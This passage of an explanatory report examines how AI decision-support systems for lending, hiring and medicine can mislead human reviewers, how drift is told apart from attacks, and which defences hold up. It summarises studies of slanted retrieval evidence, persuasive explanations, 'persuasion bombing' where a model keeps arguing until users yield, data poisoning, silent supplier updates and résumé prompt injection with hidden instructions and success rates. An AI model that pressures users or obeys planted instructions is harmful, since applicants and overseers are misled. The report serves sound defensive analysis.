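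The gap of −0.06 overstates how easily participants were fooled. A participant who recognised a wrong answer would probably say she had relied on her own knowledge, which would exclude her rating from the group used to calculate that gap. Across all ratings, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, too large a difference to attribute to chance, so participants could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though not well. They never had to make a decision, so the ratings do not show how many wrong answers they would have acted on.

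### Why p = .253 does not prove equality

Fan and colleagues call the scores of 4.53 and 4.59 nearly identical, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .253). If the true difference were zero, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 25% of the time. That is a good reason not to claim a difference, but it does not rule one out. An experiment with ten participants would probably have found no significant difference even if people strongly distrusted wrong answers.

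A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value alone. A difference of 0.06 with a p-value of .253 implies a standard error of about 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.16. To claim equality, researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. These data support the claim if a difference of 0.2 points would be unimportant, but not if 0.1 points would matter. The interval is approximate because the analysis treated all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 40 of them.

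### The most exposed tasks and people

Trust depended heavily on the subject of the question, as the table shows.

| Subject | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |

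In business and medicine, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in these fields can easily sound factual and authoritative. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, it fell from 4.98 for right answers to 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions wrong answers scored 0.20 points higher than right ones. A loan officer would probably notice an explanation that adds up the bakery's debts incorrectly, but would find it much harder to judge a claim that seasonal bakeries usually recover within two quarters.

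Younger and less formally educated participants distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap, the average rating of wrong answers minus that of right answers, was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 for those aged 65 and over, although the older group was small. The researchers also count people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers 4.61 on average. But these people rated right answers 5.78, so their gap of −1.17 was the largest of any initial-trust group. They noticed errors well but started from a higher level of trust. Whether they would accept more wrong answers depends on how much trust a person needs before acting.

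The most convincing explanations tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals were less convincing. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study with 120 participants, likewise found that people were most vulnerable to appeals to authority and recovered from them most slowly. The exact ranking of styles is less certain. Fan and colleagues compared 126 combinations, with only about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, so chance probably affected which ranked highest.

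### When the evidence itself is slanted

In the explanation study, participants could at least compare the answer with what they already knew. Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a harder situation in *The Illusion of Choice*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used a retrieval-augmented system with planted material in its sources and hidden instructions to slant how it presented the evidence. The decisions were artificial and had known right answers. Manipulation lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 points for AI agents deciding on a person's behalf.

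Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation. Among people whose system was working normally, 30% also suspected manipulation, so part of the 60% may reflect general suspicion rather than detection.

False alarms matter most when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 loan applications contain manipulated evidence, and that a loan officer detects it as accurately as people did in this experiment. She would catch 6 of the 10 but also flag 297 (30%) of the 990 other applications, so only about one flagged application in fifty would be manipulated. Working officers would presumably be less suspicious than people in an experiment about manipulation, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer of the 10.

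When they received new evidence, AI agents corrected their initial decisions in 93% of cases, compared with 40% for people. But their false-positive rate was 48%, which would mean about 475 false alarms in the same example. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) found that language models reacted more strongly than people to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, so a bank can't assume that an AI reviewer is harder to influence than a human one.

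### The argument that attacks limit themselves

Fan and colleagues were more hopeful in their 2025 position paper. They argued that people trust a system because it performs well, so an attacker who causes visible errors too often will soon make them stop relying on it. Once an officer ignores the system, further attacks on it cannot change her decisions.

A simulation of ten decisions in a row supported this. The AI was right 80% of the time and the person 90%. The person followed the AI only while her reliance on it stayed above a threshold, and her reliance fell after bad results and recovered after good ones. Two attacks did more damage than any larger number, and they did the most damage when one came at the start and the other at the end, because reliance recovered in between.

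A simpler calculation from the same paper's assumptions shows how much the number of wrong decisions depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. It assumes that the attacker strikes once, the attack always succeeds, and the person works alone after seeing the error. The table gives the expected number of wrong decisions out of ten.

| | No attack | Attack on the first decision | Attack on the last decision |
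|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 80% of the time | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| AI right 95% of the time | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.45 |

In the top row, the early attack slightly improves the results, because it leads the person to stop relying on a system that performs worse than she does. In the bottom row, the early attack does more damage than the late one, because after one wrong decision the person loses trust in the AI and works alone, making an average of 0.9 further errors when the AI would have made 0.45. A rival trying to harm the bank could therefore gain from an obvious attack, because officers would keep rejecting good advice after it ended.

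The simulation also assumes that an attack can never mislead the person's own judgement, and that bad results immediately reduce her reliance on the AI. Neither assumption fits lending well, because a forged statement can deceive the loan officer as well as the model, and a default may come years after the decision.

### What people do after seeing errors

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of visible errors on real people. In their third experiment, 420 students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice from an AI on five of them. For the first four, the advice was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, the AI argued for a wrong answer. Some students exchanged messages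 with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint. In half the conditions, students were shown the right answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Earlier advice | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

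When students got feedback, the AI's errors removed much of its influence, as the position paper predicts. Without feedback, students who had received four wrong answers in conversation were no more cautious than those who had received four right ones. They were in fact 10 points less cautious, but that difference could easily be chance. Even with feedback, an AI that had just been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of students in the first experiment, where they were unsure about the last question.

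The top row is more relevant to fraud, because someone who submits one forged application among hundreds of honest ones is exploiting a system with a good record. Feedback on the AI's record made students more likely to accept its one wrong answer (67% with feedback, 38% without it), because they had reasonably learned that the AI was reliable.

The self-limiting argument therefore applies best to frequent attacks with quick, visible results. If someone repeatedly falsifies a shop's sales forecasts, the manager will see unsold yoghurt within a week and stop following the system. The explanation study is a better guide to rare attacks on decisions that are hard to check, such as loans. Average trust in that study fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over 40 questions, although three quarters of the answers were wrong.

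People can also notice errors without recognising an attack. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students whose AI was always wrong thought it about equally likely that the AI was making mistakes (5.7 on a 7-point scale) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). A loan officer who rejects a bad recommendation may assume that the software misread a figure and so not report it.

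### Good advice with misleading wording

Advice can still improve people's decisions when nobody has manipulated it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered alone, read an unmanipulated analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Over 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

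On average across the models, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of trials. Fewer than half of the initial answers were right, so about 6% of the right answers were lost. In one case, a participant correctly decided that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed no treatment, but switched after the model's analysis stressed that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

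Participants gave up right answers more often when the model's answer was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%). In 19 cases, they switched to a wrong answer even though the model had chosen the right one, so something other than the model's conclusion must have changed their minds. The wording of the analysis is a plausible cause, and many participants said they had deferred to the AI as an expert. But some may have had second thoughts regardless of what they read. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no group that reconsidered its answers without reading an analysis. Second thoughts may also account for part of the gain in accuracy.

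Explanations can make reviewers follow an AI more often without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposed innovations. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI advice screened better than those who worked alone. The rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Evaluators were also more likely to defer to a wrong recommendation when it came with an explanation, according to *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a Computerworld article reposted by APH Networks.

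In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), in-house reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes as part of their ordinary work. With an AI's findings on screen, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. When two reviewers checked the same advertisements with the findings hidden, they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average.

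The reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, although only 46% of such findings matched the judgements of people who had not seen the AI's findings. If both rates apply to the same 100 findings, the reviewers accepted at least 29 (75 − 46) of the 54 that did not match. Some of those 29 may have been real faults that the people without the AI's findings missed. Even so, reviewers who accept most of what the system shows them provide little independent protection.

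### Remedies for reviewers

The popular suggestion of asking officers to decide before they see the recommendation is clearly not enough. Participants in the medical study and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues all answered first, and the advice still misled many of them. Neither study included people who saw the advice from the start, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Confidence in the first answer does seem to help. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, the odds of being persuaded were about 24% lower for each additional 10 points of confidence. But officers may become attached to their first answers, like the dermatologists who rejected 90% of the AI's correct advice when they had started out wrong.

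Showing officers the original documents means they don't have to rely on a language model's summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Someone who sees only the summary can't correct for that. A bank statement may itself be forged, however, so officers also need a source that the applicant did not supply. Even then they may not use it well, since only 40% of the people in *The Illusion of Choice* corrected their decisions after new evidence. Fan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having software check every figure and citation in an explanation and label each one as verified or unverifiable.

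A bank could also show reviewers less persuasive text. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, wrong advice persuaded 42% of students in conversation but only 17% as a bare hint. But conversation also contains clues about the truth. On the first question of the first two experiments, before the AI had any track record, students accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. There was no such difference with bare hints. A short table of the facts behind a recommendation might keep the clues and leave out the rhetoric, but that would need testing.

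Officers who question a chatbot's advice can also face what MIT Sloan calls "persuasion bombing", in which the language model produces increasingly forceful arguments for its answer until the user gives in. MIT Sloan recommends checking facts outside the chat but gives no figures for how much this helps.

Managers can mix planted test cases, which are files with known faults, into an officer's normal work. These could give officers the quick feedback that loans don't provide, though the best measured evidence is indirect. Feedback reduced the influence of an always-wrong AI from 48% to 21%, but it raised the influence of a previously reliable one. Telling officers how often the system was right could therefore make them less alert to a rare forgery. The planted files should resemble real attacks and appear often enough for officers to expect them.

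The bank can also use the planted files to measure how well its reviewers detect forgeries. If officers catch 36 of 60 planted files, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 71%. The bank should count how many genuine files the officers reject over the same period, because an officer could catch every forgery by rejecting every file.

More time probably helps reviewers, but the evidence is thin. In their position paper, Fan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people under tight deadlines tended to follow the AI, while those with more time decided more accurately. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive, but the result was barely significant and the extra messages may not have been the cause.

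Spending ten more minutes reviewing each of 1,000 loan applications a month would take about 167 hours, or £5,000 if an officer costs £30 an hour. The extra time would cover its cost if it prevented the total loss of one £20,000 loan every four months. It would be cheaper to spend the extra time only on larger loans, or on those where the model relied on unverified income.

### An experiment with working loan officers

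Most of these participants were students or online workers, and few faced any consequences for a bad decision. A more convincing experiment would test loan officers at work, under their usual targets and deadlines. A bank could mix copies of old applications into their work and block any payment on them, so that no customer or money is at risk. The officers would agree to the trial beforehand without knowing which applications were part of it.

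About 2% of the files would contain manipulated evidence that leads the system to a wrong recommendation. Half of those would come with plain reasons and half with persuasive ones, to separate the effect of the false evidence from the effect of the wording. Other officers would review unaltered versions of the same applications, to measure how often people reject a sound recommendation. The bank would then randomly assign officers to the current routine or to one of the remedies: deciding first, seeing independent sources, receiving feedback on planted cases, or having more time.

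The main outcomes should be decisions and money, not trust ratings. Each group would need about 95 manipulated files to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. If manipulated files make up 2% of the workload, that means 4,750 files per group, or a month's work for roughly 24 officers handling 200 files each. Each group would need more files if some officers are much more alert than others, because additional decisions by the same officer would then provide less new information.

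Detecting a gain of 5 points instead of 20 would take roughly 16 times as many manipulated files, or about 1,500 per group. A bank that ran the smaller trial and found no significant difference could not conclude that the remedy was useless.

The trial should run for several months, since officers may become careless by the tenth week. It should also record what they do after rejecting a manipulated file. An officer who mistakes a forgery for a typing error may stop that loan, but the applicant can send the same statement to another officer the next day.

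## Whether drift can be detected, and told apart from an attack

Twenty similar forged files form a pattern, even though each one may look normal to a loan officer. Firms therefore also monitor their systems over time for changes in the applications, recommendations and results. Fraud may cause such changes, but so may a change in the price of flour or a new version of the model.

### Inputs, outcomes and the system itself

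Let x stand for what a bank knows about an applicant and y for whether she repays. Drift can take three forms:

- **The inputs change.** The bank sees a different mix of x, for example because it has started advertising in seaside towns and more seasonal bakeries apply.
- **The relation between input and outcome changes.** The same x now leads to a different y, as when higher energy prices push more bakeries into default.
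- **The system changes.** The same x now gets a different recommendation, because the supplier has updated the model or someone has edited its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every request.

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) call a change in the inputs alone virtual drift and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes real drift. Real drift makes the model's rules wrong, but virtual drift may not, so a bank that retrains its model whenever the mix of applicants shifts can waste money.

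Sometimes only the measurement changes, as in an example from *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). A scorecard treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender then checks everybody's record for marketing, which adds one enquiry to every file. Many people now look riskier, although nothing about them has changed.

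### The population stability index

Lenders usually watch for changed inputs with the population stability index. They sort applicants into groups and compare each group's share when they built the model, qⱼ, with its share now, Pⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. Suppose a bank groups applicants by account balance:

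| Balance | Share before | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |

The total is 0.063, below the customary alarm, even though the high-balance group has grown by half.

Now suppose that 20 of 10,000 applicants forge their statements to move from the low group to the high one. The shares change by 0.2 percentage points, to 49.8% and 20.2%, and the index is about 0.00003. Chance alone would produce an index of about 0.0002 on average in a sample of that size. It would take nearly 1,300 such forgeries to raise the index to 0.1. The index detects shifts in a whole population, so it can miss an attack that changes only a few chosen cases.

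A bank can look more closely by calculating the index for each branch. If all 20 forgeries came through one branch with 100 applications, the shares there would move from 50/30/20 to 30/30/40, and the index would be 0.24. But chance affects the index more in small groups. Among 100 branches of that size, about two would exceed 0.1 every three months without any forgery.

Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness in large samples. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it flags a change that hardly any lender would care about. Du Pisanie and colleagues also warn that shifts in two characteristics can cancel out, leaving the average predicted risk unchanged, and that the index does not show the reason for a shift, which an analyst still has to find.

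### Outcomes that arrive late or never

If the same kinds of bakery keep applying but more of them fail, the index stays at zero. To detect this change, the bank has to wait for repayment results and compare them with its predictions, which US supervisors already expect of banks that follow their guidance. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a typical outcome period of 12 months, with default usually meaning three missed payments.

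Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month, and the true default risk jumps from 5% to 8% in January. By the time the January loans complete their 12 months, the bank has made 12,000 loans at the higher risk and should expect 360 more defaults than its model predicted. With the bakery loan's figures, each extra default costs £13,500 compared with a repaid loan, so the bank would be £4.86 million worse off than predicted.

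A bank can't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so drift can stay hidden indefinitely. Suppose energy prices fall and seasonal bakeries become safe borrowers again. The model keeps rejecting them, so the bank gets no repayment data on them, and the default rate among approved borrowers looks fine. The bank discovers the mistake only if it lends to some of these bakeries as a test.

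*Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (Santhanam, 2020) describes a monitor that uses only a model's answers and its confidence in them, so it doesn't need data on how decisions turned out. At a bank, a fall in confidence can show within days that new applications look unfamiliar. But a good forgery looks familiar, so the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the monitor may miss it.

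### Continuous tests and their false alarms

Shops get results quickly enough to test for drift every week. One common method adds up small excesses until they are too large to ignore. Suppose a shop's yoghurt forecasts are usually wrong by about 10 tubs. The manager could calculate:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 12)

Here eₜ is this week's error, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 20. At the usual error, S stays at or near zero. If errors rise to 18 tubs, S grows by 6 a week and passes 20 in the fourth week. A single week with an error of 30 adds only 18, and S then shrinks.

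The Page-Hinkley test works similarly. ADWIN, another popular method, compares the average of older data with that of newer data. Many such detectors first give a warning, and the system starts storing recent cases. If a second signal confirms the change, the system trains a replacement model on those cases.

Repeated testing for drift makes a false alarm more likely. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent from week to week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Cutting the weekly chance to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but the test will then take longer to detect real drift.

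*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can drift in patterns that common detection methods miss. For example, a monitor that compares whole months would overlook a change that affects the first week of every month in the same way.

### Stored cases and a frozen model

A bank can narrow down the cause by holding either the applications or the system constant. It can periodically run a fixed set of old applications through the live system, and it can run new applications through a frozen copy of the old system. The table shows what the bank should find if only one thing has changed.

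| What has changed | Old cases on the live system | New cases on the frozen system | Defaults among people with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | As before | Different | As before |
| Relation between input and outcome | As before | As before | Different |
| Model or prompt | Different | As before | May differ |

Suppose the approval rate falls from 70% to 60%, and the frozen system approves 66% of the new applications. Then 4 points of the fall come from changes in the applicants and 6 from changes in the system.

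*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines change detection as deciding whether a model still has the parameters it had at an initial stage. If someone had already tampered with the model by then, the comparison would not reveal it. A bank that rents its model usually can't save a copy, so it depends on the supplier to keep the old version available.

The table has no separate row for forgery. When applicants forge inflated balances, the inputs change slightly, and these applicants then default more often than others with the same score. The method shows whether a change occurred inside or outside the system, but not whether applicants were honest.

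### Silent updates by suppliers

A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine companies disclose about the models they offer through their own interfaces. All nine used versioned names. Five documented how customers could stay on a chosen version, and two published which version a general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in the safety evaluation. One name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

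Besides the model, a supplier can also change the hidden prompt, the safety filters, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. Verification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents. Abraham and Bucknall scored suppliers on disclosure, mostly from public documents, so their results do not show how often suppliers make unannounced changes.

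*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only jumps far outside a service's normal range. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 were in models whose weights anyone can download, and none were in the 19 services from OpenAI.

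Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 US cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, return the necessary probabilities. The method also does not show what caused a change or whether it would alter any business decision. When the researchers asked four suppliers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

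In 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, on three occasions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the explanation given was rogue employees for two of these failures and a bad update for the third. An outside monitor could have shown each time that Grok's answers had changed, but finding out whether an insider or a mistake was responsible required knowing who edited the prompt and whether they had permission.

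Concern about such changes goes back at least to a 2023 study of ChatGPT, which found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June that year. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites this finding and says the model's version had not changed, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study explicitly compared different versions. The study is therefore better evidence that an update can break working software than that suppliers change models secretly, and firms have long since replaced the models it tested.

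### Different answers from an unchanged system

Before a firm blames an update for a changed answer, it has to know how much the answers vary without one. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) gave five language models three kinds of financial task, repeating each 16 times. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. The table shows the share of identical outputs.

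| Model | Questions about company filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With a little randomness allowed, even Qwen2.5-7B fell to 56% on the questions about filings but stayed at 100% on the other two tasks.

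Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work better than large ones, but they tested only five models, which is too few to establish that. They also cite research that traces such variation to how servers batch requests, so server set-up may matter more than model size. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite. With only 16 runs, a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%.

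A bank also doesn't need identical wording for a decision, because two differently worded answers can both approve the loan. Identical wording matters more when an auditor wants to reproduce the stated reasons. Consistency doesn't show that an answer is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake 16 times.

Average scores can hide variation in individual answers. *QuantEval* (2026), a finance benchmark, ran three commercial models three times each with considerable randomness. The standard deviation of their scores for answering questions and for reasoning was less than half a percentage point. But if a model got 80 of 100 loan decisions right on one run, then on the next got 10 of those wrong and 10 of the others right, its accuracy would still be 80% even though 20 applicants would get a different decision.

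A bank should rerun its stored cases several times while the system is unchanged to see how many answers normally differ between runs. If 10 of 500 normally differ, 10 changed answers after an update are no cause for concern, but 30 are.

### How an attacker can imitate drift

Planted data can look like a real change in the world. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish scattered false records from a coherent set that forms a believable pattern. A filter may remove some of the scattered records because they resemble errors, but a coherent set can trigger a drift alarm by itself. For example, if planted sales records make it look as if customers have switched to oat yoghurt, a shop's system may start ordering oat yoghurt that customers don't want.

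An attacker can also plant data during real drift, so that the system learns contradictory patterns and adapts slowly or not at all. Even when staff recognise an attack, they spend hours checking strange cases instead of labelling useful ones.

Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to become more visible over time, and attacks to come in bursts and make up a small share of the data. This difference is a weak clue for telling them apart, since an attacker can start small and build up slowly.

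*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) offers a better way to tell an attack from ordinary drift. An attacker's changes depend on the model he is trying to fool, whereas most drift detectors assume that changes are unrelated to the model, as a rise in flour prices is unrelated to a bank's lending rules. Suppose the bank raises the balance it requires from £3,000 to £4,000 without announcing it. If the cluster of applicants' balances moves within weeks from just above £3,000 to just above £4,000, some applicants are responding to the rule. They may not be cheating, so the bank would have to check where the money came from.

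### Retraining on planted data

Many firms deal with drift by regularly retraining their models on recent data. If the retraining is automatic, it may include data that an attacker has planted.

Suppose a bank has made 200 loans to a certain kind of business, and 15% of the borrowers (30) defaulted. On the bakery loan's terms, the bank breaks even at a default rate of about 11%, so it rightly refuses such applicants. Someone then adds 100 false records of repaid loans. The apparent default rate falls to 30/300 = 10%, and the retrained model starts approving loans that lose an average of £525 each.

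Using only recent data makes this worse. If the bank retrains on the latest 100 genuine loans, 15 of which defaulted, plus the 100 false records, the apparent default rate is 15/200 = 7.5%. Discarding old data sooner lets a model adapt faster to a real change, but it also gives each planted record more weight.

In this example, the false records are suspiciously good. Even if the true default risk were only 5%, the chance that all 100 borrowers would repay would be about 0.6%. A more careful attacker would include a few defaults. The bank could still catch him by matching each new record to an actual payment, unless he could also alter the payment records.

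### Letting old decisions lose weight

The same problem arises when a system looks up past decisions instead of retraining. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, measured what happens when old decisions gradually lose influence. They simulated 2,000 customer-support tickets over four quarters. In the last three quarters, either 10% or 40% of the tickets repeated earlier questions whose right answer had changed.

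For each new ticket, the system retrieved up to five similar past decisions, ranked by:

score = similarity × λⁿ

Here n is the number of decisions stored since the past decision. With λ = 1, a decision's age doesn't affect its weight. With λ = 0.99861, a decision loses half its weight after about 500 newer ones, which is the number of tickets in one quarter. The table shows the share of final decisions that were wrong.

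| Changed tickets per quarter | Old decisions | Error on changed tickets | Error on stable tickets | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Keep full weight | 34.1% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 10% | Lose weight | 25.2% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 40% | Keep full weight | 25.5% | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| 40% | Lose weight | 22.9% | 3.9% | 9.6% |

Decay reduced errors on tickets where the relevant knowledge had changed but increased them on stable tickets. In the 10% condition, it prevented about 13 errors on changed tickets and caused about 43 on stable ones. It would therefore be worthwhile only if an error on a changed ticket did more than about three times as much harm as one on a stable ticket. In the 40% condition, it prevented about as many errors as it caused.

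The system also decided when it could act alone, based on an estimate of how often it agreed with people's final decisions. When older agreements counted for less in this estimate, the share of final decisions the system made itself rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. In the 40% condition, the overall error rate then rose by about 0.9 percentage points. Once the system acts alone, nobody compares most of its answers with a person's, so the estimate can go out of date. Mazzoni and Failla therefore consider periodic human review necessary.

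The tickets were artificial, the people were simulated, and nobody attacked the system. An attack would probably make decay riskier at first, because under this formula a false decision planted today counts twice as much as an equally similar genuine one from a quarter ago. The false decision would also lose weight over time, unless the attacker kept planting new ones or the system copied the false answer into its own later decisions.

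### Evidence that separates drift from attack

Suppose defaults among a bank's small-business borrowers rise from 50 to 80 in 1,000. Several checks would help the bank decide whether it is facing drift or fraud:

- **Independent records.** The bank compares the incomes on file with tax records. If the figures were true, the borrowers had bad luck or the model is out of date. If many were inflated in the applicants' favour, fraud is more likely.
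- **Other lenders.** A rise in energy prices should affect bakeries at every bank, while an attack on one bank's model should mostly affect that bank. A fraud ring may target several banks, however.
- **Links between cases.** Honest borrowers in trouble have little in common beyond their trade and their town. Forged files may share a document layout, a telephone number or a bank account.
- **Access logs.** If the stored cases now get different answers, the bank checks who changed the model, the prompt or the document store, and whether that person had permission.

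No single check is conclusive, but a bank can estimate how much each one should change its view. Suppose one in ten such rises in defaults was an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 9. The bank then finds an unusual layout shared by a dozen of the defaulted files. If that happens in 60% of attacks and 2% of ordinary downturns, the finding multiplies the odds by 30, to 30 to 9, or a probability of about 77%. That is enough to justify an investigation but not to accuse any one borrower. Few banks have enough confirmed attacks to know these rates, so the figures they use will be partly guesswork.

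Drift and attack can also happen together, because a hard winter gives struggling owners a reason to inflate their figures. Of the 30 extra defaults, perhaps 8 came from owners the bank would have refused if it had known their true income. Better document checks would have stopped those 8 loans. The other 22 borrowers told the truth, and the bank needs a model that reflects current energy prices.

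## Which defences hold up, and what they cost

Checking documents against outside records is one of several defences that a firm can add to a system already in use. Separating instructions from data protects more thoroughly against planted commands, but it usually means rebuilding the system. The following defences are easier to add:

- **Input cleaning:** software reduces each document to the text that a person would see on the page before the model reads it.
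- **A warning prompt:** the system's standing instructions tell the model to watch for manipulation.
- **A detector:** a separate program flags documents that look manipulated.
- **Trained resistance:** developers train the model further on examples of planted instructions, until it stops following them.
- **Combined sources:** the system draws on several documents in such a way that one false document cannot settle the decision.

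All of them can also harm honest applicants, which few tests measure.

### Hidden text in résumés

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, measured both how well defences protect and what harm they do. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job adverts from 14 fields, and used text similarity to match each person with up to five jobs. After matching, 699 jobs had at least one applicant. They tested a random sample, which the paper describes once as 150 pairs and once as 150 jobs. Language models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match.

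The researchers then manipulated the profiles in four ways, trying each in four places:

- an instruction to treat the candidate as a strong match;
- hidden keywords taken from the job advert;
- hidden work experience that the candidate never had;
- hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements.

An attack succeeded if the candidate's rating rose. The table shows the success rates for some of the models.

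| Model | Instruction | Keywords | False experience | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, little reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, much reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the last two rows are still useful. Letting the same model reason for longer cut the average attack success rate from about 95% to 21%, but made its answers slower and more expensive.

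The attacks helped unsuitable candidates as well as borderline ones. Three people with hiring experience agreed that 19 of the candidates they rated were unsuitable. The models rejected 94.7% of these without an attack, but 42.2% moved up to a potential or strong match with one.

### What the two defences did

Mu and colleagues tested two defences, a warning prompt and extra training. The prompt was a single sentence telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. For the training, they inserted an unrelated instruction into each of 10,000 ordinary examples from a public dataset, none of them résumés, and taught the model to point out the instruction instead of following it. Most of the inserted instructions were harmless, so the model had to learn to spot instructions that were out of place rather than ones that looked malicious.

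| Defence | All attacks that succeeded | "Relaxed requirements" attacks that succeeded | Unaltered candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Warning prompt | 32.1% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Training | 26.8% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The paper's abstract reports attack reductions of 10.1%, 15.4% and 26.3%, but these are percentage points, the differences between the rates in the table. Relative to the starting rate of 42.2%, the reductions are 24%, 36% and 62%.

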